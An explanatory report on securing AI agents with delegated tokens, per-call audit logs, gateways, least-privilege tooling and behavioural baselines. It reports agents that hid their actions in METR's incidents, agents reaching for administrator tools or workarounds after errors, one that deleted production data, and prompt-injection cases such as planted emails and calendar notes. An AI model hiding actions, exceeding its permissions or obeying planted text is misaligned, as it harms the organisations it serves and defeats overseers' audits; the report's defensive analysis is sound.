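The oldest failure of this kind is the confused deputy, an intermediary that uses authority its requester doesn't have. Suppose the invoice agent calls the database with its own service account, which can read and cancel any invoice. A customer plants an instruction in an email, and the reminder agent reads it and asks the invoice agent to cancel that customer's debt. Ines isn't allowed to cancel invoices, but the call succeeds, and the log shows only a permitted action by the invoice agent. If the call had used a token narrowed from Ines's permissions, the database would have rejected it.

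A program can also ask for more permissions than it needs by combining several scopes and services in one request. Under the standard, such a request covers every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read customer records and write email drafts might request the scopes "read" and "write" at both systems, which would amount to four permissions, including the rights to change customer records and read email. Requesting a separate token for each system would avoid this.

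Narrowing each token still doesn't limit the tokens' combined access. If an agent starts 40 subagents and each may read 250 records, together they can read 10,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such totals and enforcement at the moment of each call as the field's two main unresolved gaps.

Millstone and colleagues tested a form of that enforcement. They gave agents tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work, and ran some of the agents through a checkpoint that narrowed each call and filtered each response. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, when its answer contained an exact protected value, or when a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% without the checkpoint and 0.2% with it. When each cluster of related trials counted equally,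 the reduction was about 41 percentage points. The agents also fulfilled fewer tasks with the checkpoint, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. Because the experiment included deliberate attacks, the 57.6% rate doesn't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. All the researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a version of the checkpoint in production.

### Proposals and the Model Context Protocol

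Token exchange is a finished standard, but the additions that agents need are mostly drafts. In June 2026 the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) met to discuss how to handle them all. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher had used Claude to search for proposals about agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher argued that agents need more than a subject field and an actor field, and called audit a gap. Others complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

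The participants also disagreed about how much of the existing systems to replace. Dick Hardt doubted that OAuth has the right foundation and pointed to a new protocol, AAuth, which he said had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman thought a larger overhaul might eventually be needed but wanted practical fixes to existing systems in the meantime. The IETF's draft of the group's new charter includes delegation for automated agents that work across organisations.

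The proposals closest to this problem are at different stages:

- McGuinness's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit. The April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.
- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. This is also an individual draft.
- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted their draft, so it now has a group behind it, but it is not yet a standard.
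- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's login service vouch for an employee to another service. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed it in June as a working group document.

The OpenID Foundation maintains the most common standard for single sign-on. Its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, favours explicit delegation over letting agents impersonate users. The paper sets out a general direction and isn't a specification that developers can implement.

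The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has moved faster, and its current version came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and the software around an agent is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and requires a server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. If the server calls another API, it must use a separate token instead of forwarding the client's.

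Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that forwarding tokens is banned because it lets clients bypass controls such as rate limits and prevents the server from telling clients apart, which damages the audit trail. But the ban doesn't ensure that the new token names both the actor and whoever it acts for. If the server calls the customer database with its own account, the database will log only the server.

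An optional MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, uses the identity assertion from the IETF draft. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The company's login service signs a statement of the employee's identity, and the tool's login service exchanges it for an access token. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, the employee sees no consent page, and the tool becomes available once an administrator enables it. This spares staff repeated prompts but removes one piece of evidence that the employee knew about the connection, so the organisation should log which administrator enabled the tool and when. Anyone who relies on the extension for detection should check that the final token identifies the agent as well as the employee.

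An agent's permissions are harder to keep narrow during a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, notes that a task may need more permissions as it goes on, and that under the July version of MCP, a client requesting new scopes should keep the ones it requested earlier. An agent that runs all day could therefore end up with far more access than any one step requires.

### What to record for each call

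The customer's complaint would take minutes to investigate if the organisation kept an entry like this for every tool call:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:20:31.402 | Put calls in order |
| User | Ines | Find the person whose authority the agents used |
| Agent | Reminder agent, then invoice agent | Follow the chain |
| Run | 512, then 73 | Separate this run from others of the same program |
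| Task | T-2207, "find overdue accounts and draft reminders" | Judge whether the call fits the job |
| Tool | get_invoices | See which function the model requested |
| Resource | Invoices of customer 4417 | List everyone who read them |
| Arguments | A digest of the inputs | Match this call with others |
| Amount returned | 3 invoices, 6 kilobytes | Measure a possible leak |
| Decision | Allowed under "invoices.read" | Find refused calls and the rule applied |

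The team could search for the customer, find the run, and list everything else the agent read during it. A detector can also use the task identifier to add up the records that all 40 subagents read. Surapani and colleagues would include in the log the delegated scope and evidence of where the content that led to a call came from. In the GitHub demonstration, evidence of the content's origin would have linked the read of private code to the public problem report the agent had just opened.

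Logging arguments needs care because they can contain customer names, search terms or whole messages. The log can instead store a digest, a short code that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and recovering the text from an ordinary digest alone is impractical unless the input is short. For example, if the organisation has 50,000 customer numbers, anyone with the log can calculate all 50,000 digests in well under a second and find the match. A keyed digest prevents this because it also depends on a secret held outside the log. An analyst can still see that two calls had identical inputs, but can't see when two inputs differ only by a single planted sentence.

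No single component has all the information in the table. The software around the agent can log the task, and the database can log how many records it returned. The team can combine these logs by giving each request a random number that is passed along with each call and logged by every component.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Some of the agents in METR's 44 incidents hid what they had done, and an attacker who takes over an agent has reason to make it do the same. An honest agent can also be wrong, because a language model generates its account of earlier actions the same way it generates any other text. The organisation can still store the agent's stated reasons if analysts can tell them apart from facts that another system recorded.

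The entry should therefore come from a gateway, a proxy like the one that adds API keys for agents, placed so that it handles every call. Millstone and colleagues place both the policy check and the audit record at such a point. The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from anything the model writes, because an agent that could name itself in a tool call could give another agent's name, use that agent's permissions, and have the call logged under that name. The gateway also keeps the API's credential, so the agent can't use it to bypass the gateway. A call that reaches the API another way will appear only in the API's own log, so regularly comparing the two logs will reveal it.

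The gateway should record its decision before it forwards the call and add the result afterwards. If it logged only completed calls, a crash could leave no record of a deletion that had already happened. When the logging system fails, the gateway must either block calls or forward them without a central record. A reasonable compromise would be to refuse deletions, exports and payments until the log recovers, but allow routine reads and hold their records in a local queue.

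An infrastructure engineer with administrator rights could erase his own log entries, so the log belongs in a separate system with separate administrators, where the gateway can add entries but not change them. A hash chain makes tampering detectable because each entry includes a digest of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the system could recalculate the whole chain, so the system should also send its latest digest to an independent location, say once a minute. An intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without detection.

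None of this proves that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. Official guidance is also still missing. In February, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to bind those actions to a person's authorisation, but they offered no answers.

### The privacy of monitored staff

Logging the full content of every prompt, argument and response can help a detector distinguish a hijacked agent from a busy one, but storing it costs much more. If an entry like the one in the table takes 1 kilobyte, 10 million calls a day produce 10 gigabytes. If full content averages 50 kilobytes a call, the same calls produce 500 gigabytes a day, or about 180 terabytes a year. More seriously, the log becomes a second copy of the customer database, with passwords and private messages mixed in, and a thief could read it all by breaking into just one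 system.

Prompts can reveal more than API calls. Ines might ask her agent to reschedule meetings around hospital appointments and to help her word a complaint about her manager. A metadata log would record a few calendar changes and one document, but a security analyst reading a content log would learn about her health and her dispute.

In the European Union, a log that identifies Ines contains personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so her employer needs a legal basis for keeping it. Employers usually rely on a legitimate interest in security rather than on consent, which employees can seldom refuse freely. The employer must tell staff what it records and why, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Before monitoring staff systematically, it will often have to assess the risks to them in writing. It can't simply reuse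 security logs to measure how hard people work.

Notice matters in human rights law as well. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because the national courts had not properly examined whether the engineer knew the extent of the monitoring in advance, what justified it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, a works council, which represents staff, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. US federal law restricts employers much less, though New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

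An employer can reduce the intrusion with pseudonymous logs, which replace names with codes. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the minimum necessary data in tokens, and note that this may mean identifying the user by a pseudonym. A detector works just as well with codes as long as each person's code stays the same, because it can learn that U-3081 normally reads 40 records a day without the person's name. Pseudonyms also prevent analysts from looking up a colleague out of curiosity and reduce the harm if a log leaks.

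The codes give only limited protection, though. The employer can reverse them, so the data remain personal under EU law. Anyone who knows which customers Ines handles could probably work out her code in a few minutes, and an agent named "ines-inbox-agent" would reveal her identity. Codes also slow down investigations. To judge an alert, an analyst needs to know whether U-3081 changed jobs last week or is on holiday, and at night nobody may be available to release the name. Changing the codes every month would improve privacy, but the detector would have to learn everyone's behaviour again.

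Most organisations would probably do best to show analysts a stable code with a job title and region, and to require a second person's approval before releasing a name. An analyst can suspend the token behind a code without learning whose it is, so urgent action doesn't have to wait for approval. The log should also record each release, since analysts are insiders too.

Metadata and content also need different retention periods. Williams's thefts were months apart on average, so a log deleted after 30 days would rarely have held evidence of more than one theft. The organisation might keep metadata for a year or longer if it can justify the need, and delete full content after two weeks unless an investigator has attached it to a case.

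## Setting the smallest sufficient permissions

The log used to trace a leak also shows which permissions nobody uses, and most organisations have many of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Removing these unused permissions would hardly affect their rightful holders, but would prevent a thief or a misdirected agent from using them.

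### From tasks to permissions

An administrator can set up a new agent, or cut back an old one, in six steps. For the agent that drafts Ines's payment reminders, they might go like this:

1. List the agent's tasks. It finds overdue accounts and drafts reminders, which Ines sends herself.
2. Work out which API calls those tasks need: a search for invoices by due date, a read of each customer's name and email address, and the creation of a draft.
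3. Grant permissions for those calls and no others. If the email system has no scope that covers only drafts, choose the narrowest scope that includes them and note what else it permits.
4. After three months, compare the permissions with the log and list those the agent has never used.
5. Remove the unused permissions. A cautious administrator first has the gateway allow such calls for a few weeks but report each one, in case a yearly job needs them.
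6. Give the agent's owner a way to request extra access for a limited time, so that a mistaken cut costs minutes instead of days.

The task list has to come first because a log records what a principal used, which may be more than it needed. If the reminder agent reads every customer's full payment history when it needs only the balance, three months of logs will make the payment history look essential.

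Agents tend to fetch too much. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that the user's literal words required. "Check my balance" needs one call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, each model called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. Precise requests caused almost no excess, whereas vague ones led to about 2.7 times the necessary number.

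This standard is strict, since some users would welcome the extra information, but human reviewers judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral. When the researchers put an exact list of permitted tools in the prompt, the models made substantially fewer extra calls without missing more of the tools they needed. This approach requires knowing the right list in advance, which the first two steps provide.

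### Roles for people, task permissions for agents

Administrators usually give people permissions by role. Ines, for example, is an account manager for one region, so she gets the permissions that all regional account managers need. She does hundreds of small tasks a week that nobody writes down beforehand, and she would get little done if she had to request access for each. Her role changes only when her job does, so on any given day it permits far more than she will use.

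People need the most powerful permissions only occasionally, so time-limited elevation is a better way to provide them than an everyday role. Suppose an infrastructure engineer has to reset some passwords. He requests that permission for one hour and gives the support ticket number. The login service checks that he is eligible, asks for his hardware key and issues a token that has the extra scope and expires after the hour. If he does this twice a week, he holds the permission for 2 of 168 hours, or about 1.2% of the time. Someone who steals his ordinary token probably can't use it to reset passwords.

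Elevation offers less protection when the engineer himself is the attacker. The New Jersey engineer who reset hundreds of passwords might have requested the permission with an invented reason. But the request would have given a detector something to check before the damage began, and a limit of ten resets per elevation would have slowed him down.

Unlike Ines's week, an agent's run begins with a written instruction. The login service can issue a token for that run in a fraction of a second, so it is practical to set permissions for each task. Agents also need tighter limits than people because they work quickly and read text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, which is too coarse for an agent because the right permissions depend on the user, the customer and the state of the ticket. The user's role still sets the upper limit on the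 agent's permissions.

This works best for narrow tasks such as "move my meeting", which translates into a few calls, and less well for open-ended ones such as "sort out my week". Surapani and colleagues note that such a request states a goal, while a machine can enforce only an explicit list of operations, objects, recipients, times and further delegation. An agent with an open-ended job will need new permissions as it works, so it needs a way to get temporary access as much as the engineer does.

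### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to agents at five levels. Suppose Ines tells her calendar agent: "Move Thursday's 10:00 meeting with Mr Okafor to Friday at 10:00 if we're both free." The permissions could look like this:

| Level | What it controls | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The functions the model can see | Read free times, read an event, update an event | Email, files, deleting events |
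| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | One update, after checking that both people are free | An update before the check, or a second one afterwards |
| Arguments | The object and the values in the call | This event, with Friday's start and end times | Any other event, or a new guest |
| Data returned | How much of the response reaches the model | This event's title, guests and times; free and busy times on Friday | Notes, and details of other meetings |
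| Delegation | What a subagent receives | Reading Friday's free times | Updating the event |

A scope for editing a calendar typically covers every event in it. With only the first level in place, an agent could use a permitted tool to move all of Ines's meetings or invite a stranger to them. The check on arguments prevents both.

The levels also back each other up. Somebody might plant an instruction in the meeting's notes telling any agent that reads them to add an outside address to the guest list. The gateway removes the notes, so the instruction never reaches the model. If the same text reached the model another way, the gateway would still reject the new guest.

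Each level has its own weak point. Millstone and colleagues warn that hiding a tool from the model is not enough if the tool can still be called, so the gateway has to check the call as well as the list. Filtering responses doesn't hide everything. In their experiment, four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows returned. Ines's agent could similarly learn a good deal about Mr Okafor's habits by asking for his free times every day.

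The invocation level is probably the hardest to enforce, because the gateway has to track the task's progress. It can enforce simple rules, such as allowing only one update, and only after a read. It should also cancel the permission once the meeting has been rescheduled, even if the token is valid for another fifty minutes.

### MiniScope, Progent and enforcement outside the model

Ines would take longer to write these rules than to move the meeting herself, so software has to derive most of them. MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) works with the scopes that services already offer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) describes how it does this for ten applications. MiniScope compares the operations that each scope covers to find which scopes contain others. It then solves an optimisation problem to choose scopes for the agent's planned calls, and prompts the user to approve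 them.

In its simplest form, a problem of this kind assigns a cost c to each scope s, with higher costs for more powerful scopes. The variable x is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The software then finds the values of x that

minimise Σ cₛxₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 for every planned call, where the second sum includes only the scopes that permit that call.

The condition ensures that at least one chosen scope covers each call. Nobody has to write a policy by hand, but the software can choose only from the scopes that a service provides. If the narrowest suitable scope covers every event in Ines's calendar, the agent gets access to all of them.

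The system in *Progent* (2025) can be more precise because it checks the tool calls themselves. Its rules allow or forbid a call according to the tool's name and arguments. For Ines's request, one rule would allow "update event" only with this event's number and Friday's times, and a fallback would specify what happens when the agent tries anything else. Ordinary software applies the rules to every call. A language model can draft the rules from the user's request before the agent starts and revise them as tool results arrive.

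Progent has three weaknesses, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). It doesn't control what the agent writes in its answers. Its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often get wrong. And the model that revises the rules may relax them if a tool result contains a planted instruction. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe Progent as narrowing permissions automatically but expanding them only with approval, which would reduce the third weakness if the approver pays attention.

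Models can also get the first draft of the rules wrong. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling the model to be stricter can't correct both errors, so administrators should test drafted rules on real tasks before relying on them.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets the maximum permissions for a coding task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. Subagents can then receive only a subset of those permissions. Planted instructions therefore can't raise the maximum, but it also can't be raised for a genuine need that emerges midway through the task.

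All these checks run outside the agent's model. A security rule in a prompt depends on the same model that reads the attacker's text. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but point out that it only makes compliance probable and produces no record of a policy decision. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model resisted 98% of planted instructions, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A rule that compares event numbers gives the same result however many times the attacker repeats the attempt.

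The best place for the check depends on what information it needs. Software close to the model has the most information about the task, but an agent may find a way around it. The calendar's own API is much harder to bypass but often receives only a valid token, so it makes sense to check the task at the gateway and the basic permissions at the API. Millstone and colleagues also divide responsibility for the rules. Whoever is responsible for the data decides the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it.

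### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

External checks limit what an agent can do, but the model still chooses which of the permitted tools to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models choose a more powerful tool than they need. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three tools had ordinary permissions and three had greater ones, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone, so no agent needed the stronger ones.

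The agents had up to five turns, and the ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error. An agent committed a violation if it used a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Choosing high-privilege tools was much more common after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 more it chose one after an ordinary tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed. The PocketOS agent's search for a workaround after a credential mismatch fits this pattern, although a single incident is weak evidence.

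Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. For one model, it raised the refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the rate of unnecessary privilege also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary privilege to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy in October. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The first call to each ordinary tool failed and the second succeeded. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The largest improvement in tasks finished without a high-privilege tool came from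 Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Violations | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the violations, but mostly because the model tried all three ordinary tools before using a high-privilege one, which doesn't count as a violation. Labels and the instruction together increased the share of tasks finished without a high-privilege tool for seven of the eight models, but five models still finished fewer than a third of the tasks that way in their best condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a high-privilege tool, but it often stopped and reported the errors, and it finished only 20% of the tasks when given neither the labels nor the instruction.

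Violation rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's was 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may do better. The effect of tool failures is harder to dismiss. In the second study, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, and its violation rate was 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

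An administrator can avoid much of this risk by withholding the powerful tool when an ordinary one will do. Clear error messages would probably help too, because an agent told that a fault is temporary has less reason to look for a workaround.

### When two permissions are both the smallest

It is not always clear which of two permissions is smaller. Xu examined the scopes that Google publishes for 517 APIs. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s permits. A set of scopes F permits A(F), the union of M(s) over all s in F. F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient set permits a proper subset of A(F). Two sufficient sets can both be minimal if each permits an operation that the other doesn't.

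This happens with the task of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is sufficient:

| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

The first scope reaches fewer services and reveals less than the second, but it permits more changes, so an agent could do more damage with it. (Xu inferred which operations make changes largely from the type of web request, which probably explains why a read-only scope has any such operations.) Neither scope is the least privilege in every respect, so the choice depends on whether the organisation is more worried about leaks or about damage.

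Among tasks that Xu built from Google's groupings of operations, 3.2% had no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. For Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office and device-management services, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3%. These figures are based on the published permissions, and nobody knows how often working agents encounter such cases.

Permissions with the same privilege rating can give very different amounts of access. Microsoft gives the same rating to two permissions that are both minimal for the same task, although one reaches 355 API addresses and the other 11. Models also sometimes choose a riskier set of permissions than necessary. In a test, six leading models picked a minimal set in 99% of decisions, but in 22.1% another set was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

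Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. An organisation could also set a general preference, such as scopes that allow fewer changes for agents that read messages from outside, and scopes that reach fewer services for agents that handle confidential data. The choice matters less if a gateway checks each operation, because the gateway can block everything outside the task whichever scope the token carries. The choice still matters if somebody steals the token and can bypass the gateway.

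### Blocked work, tired approvers and broad requests

Tight permissions sometimes stop legitimate work. In Millstone and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents completed fewer tasks with the checkpoint than without it. An administrator should therefore count wrongly refused calls as well as prevented attacks, and treat a high number of wrong refusals as a fault in the permissions.

Asking a person about every refusal would create too many requests. If the illustrative organisation's 2,000 agents each ran 20 times a day and one run in 20 needed an extra permission, its staff would receive 2,000 requests a day, which would take 33 hours to review at one minute each. People soon stop reading such requests. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa relay one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a prompt that people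 almost always accept provides little protection.

The other common reaction is to ask once for broad access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a programmer who wants an agent to summarise the open problem reports in one GitHub project. The agent needs only two read-only tools, but an older type of token that covers all the programmer's projects gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. A token that permits only reading in that one project would have prevented the theft in the GitHub demonstration. But later tasks might involve repairing code or working in another project, so the programmer may be tempted to use the broad token. Surapani and colleagues also warn that staff may run unregistered agents if official access is too slow.

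Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a middle way. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a short time, within limits set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions cost more. For example, reading might cost 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as access to untrusted text, private data and a way to make changes or send data out. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already held during its session, the multiplier is

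s = 1 / (1 − φ)

When an agent has one of the three elements, φ is 1/3 and each permission uses 1.5 times as much of the budget. With two, each permission uses 3 times as much, and the system refuses the third element however much budget is left. Returning a permission doesn't reset φ, because what the agent has read is still in its working text. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent had read a public report and then private code, so this rule would have blocked the public write. The proposal is still untested, and the budget amounts it assigns to permissions are somewhat arbitrary, but an organisation could adopt the ban on dangerous combinations without the budget.

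### Actions that need a second person

Surapani and colleagues would let agents do low-risk reading with a narrow token, and require the owner's renewed approval for external messages, payments, deletions, software releases and changes to permissions. This protects Ines from her agent, but it doesn't protect the organisation from Ines. Approval by a second person does, though it takes up the time of two people and loses its value if they have to give it constantly. It is best kept for rare actions that one person could use to cause serious or irreversible harm:

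- deleting a production database, its backups or large numbers of customer records;
- exporting customer data in bulk, or copying valuable trade secrets;
- granting administrator rights, or widening one's own permissions or those of one's agents;
- switching off logging or changing who controls the logs;
- paying a large sum to a new recipient;
- releasing software that handles payments or credentials.

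The limits on exports and payments should apply to daily totals, because otherwise an agent could stay below them by splitting one export into a hundred. The same list can apply to people and agents. When an agent makes the request, its owner counts as the first person, and a second agent can't replace the colleague.

The approver needs enough information to judge the request. Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the exact operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. The approver should also be able to narrow the request, not just accept or refuse it. A prompt that read "Delete volume 12, which holds the production database and its backups" would have alarmed almost anyone at PocketOS, but "Allow this action?" might not have.

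The gateway should hold the request where the agent can't alter it. The approval should cover only that request and expire if unused, and any change to the arguments should require a new approval. Millstone and colleagues add that the decision must be sent over a channel the agent can't read or forge.

Emergencies need an exception. If a database fails at 3 a.m. and no approver answers, the engineer on duty should be able to proceed alone, with an immediate alert to the security team and a review the next day. The organisation should also choose approvers who don't report to the person asking. Peter Williams was a general manager, and an employee who depended on him for promotion might have approved whatever he wanted to copy.

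## Building baselines for human users

Even with tight permissions, Ines could read every customer record in her region, so only a behavioural baseline could reveal that she was misusing her access. The simplest baseline is a count of her API calls.

### A person's own call volume

Suppose Ines read 38, 45, 41, 36, 50, 44, 39, 42, 47 and 38 customer records on her last ten working days. The mean, m, is 42. The standard deviation, s, which measures how much the count varies from day to day, is about 4.5. If she reads x records today, her score is

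z = (x − m) / s

A common rule raises an alert when z is above 3, which for Ines means 56 records or more.

| What Ines does | Records read | z | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 44 | 0.4 | No |
| Downloads all the records in her region | 3,000 | About 660 | Yes |
| Ordinary work, plus one secret file | 45 | 0.7 | No |
| Ordinary work, plus ten records to sell | 52 | 2.2 | No |
| Renews contracts at the end of the quarter | 90 | 10.7 | Yes, wrongly |

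The rule catches the bulk download but misses the secret file, because it counts records regardless of which ones they are. It also misses slow theft. Ten extra records a day would come to 2,200 in a working year, and after two weeks the extra reads would be part of Ines's baseline.

Separate counts for each database table and hour of the day make the baseline more sensitive. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company of 200 people. The company's detection system had missed all 39 cases in which an attacker moved large volumes of data and left evidence in only one log. With baselines that accounted for the hour, it found 29. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24, and all their false alerts came from nightly backups. Canale designed these baselines after discovering the gap, so the result doesn't show how well they would find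 unfamiliar attacks.

A count is also useful only if it includes all of a person's activity. When Canale removed the list linking devices to their owners, one detector's false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day because the detector treated a person's laptop and account as separate users.

Simple baselines raise too many false alarms to be used alone. In the same simulation, a set of them covering many kinds of behaviour detected 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, the set detected 7% of attacks.

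### Comparison with colleagues

Comparing Ines with other account managers would prevent the false alarm at the end of the quarter. She read 90 records that day, about 2.1 times her usual number. If her colleagues typically read twice their usual number at that time, her increase is unremarkable, but a download of 3,000 records would still stand out.

Comparing a user's counts with those of colleagues can also expose misuse that began before the baseline did. If a new account manager has copied 300 records a day since his first week, this looks normal against his own history, but no one else on the team reads nearly as many.

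Choosing the peer group is difficult. Two people can have the same job title even though one handles forty small customers and the other three large ones. In a group of four, one person's odd day noticeably changes what counts as typical. A general manager such as Peter Williams may have no real peers.

Neither kind of count would reveal that Ines opened the single secret file. Checking whether she resembles the people who already use that file is more informative than alerting whenever somebody opens a file for the first time. That alert would catch the access, but it would also go off all day as people opened other new files.

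### How Facade describes people and files

Google has used a detector built on this idea, called Facade, since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how well it did in a test. The detector covers documents, database tables, web (HTTP) requests to internal sites, and remote procedure calls (RPCs), a kind of API call between internal systems. It is meant to catch employees who abuse their access and attackers who trick an employee or steal a credential.

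Facade describes each resource by the people who have used it. It ignores the content of a file and whether somebody viewed, edited or shared it. If Ana has opened a chip plan six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, the plan's description is Ana 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Chloe 0.1. This also works for files created after training, once somebody has used them.

It describes a person mainly by four weighted lists of colleagues:

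- people who attend the same meetings, with more weight for small meetings;
- people who review the person's code or whose code the person reviews, with more weight for frequent and recent reviews;
- people with the same manager and, at half weight, those who share only their manager's manager;
- people in the same cost centre, a unit that companies use for budgeting.

The description also includes the type of job and the length of employment.

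One neural network converts the person's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A second network does the same for the resource, with a separate version for each type of resource. Facade then measures how far apart the two embeddings point, using the cosine distance:

f(a, c) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here a is the action (the use of a particular resource), c is the context (the person's description), and u and v are their respective embeddings. The score runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for nothing in common.

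Suppose Ines's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A customer contract with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.04, while a chip plan with embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96) scores 0.83. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

### Training without examples of attacks

Google has too few recorded attacks to train a detector on, and new attacks may not resemble past ones. It therefore trains Facade, its insider-threat detector, on ordinary logs, assuming that almost everything in them is harmless.

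Suppose the log shows Ines reading a customer contract and Ravi, a chip engineer, reading a chip plan. The training software labels both real events as harmless. It then swaps the people to create two invented events, Ines with the chip plan and Ravi with the contract, and labels those as suspicious. The networks learn to give the invented events higher scores. In practice, the software creates ten invented events for each real one.

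Some invented events are perfectly plausible, such as one that pairs Ines with a file used by the account manager at the next desk. With enough data these errors don't matter, because the networks learn how much more often a combination occurs in the real log than it would by chance. This ratio is called the lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))

P(a, c) is the probability that a randomly chosen event combines this action with this kind of person. P(a) and P(c) are the separate probabilities of the action and the kind of person. Their product is how often the combination would occur if people chose files at random. Here are three combinations from an imaginary log of one million events:

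| Combination | Events with the file | Events by the group | Events with both | Expected by chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip engineer, chip plan | 1,000 | 50,000 | 900 | 50 | 18 |
| Account manager, chip plan | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Patent lawyer, old patent file | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.01 | 900 |

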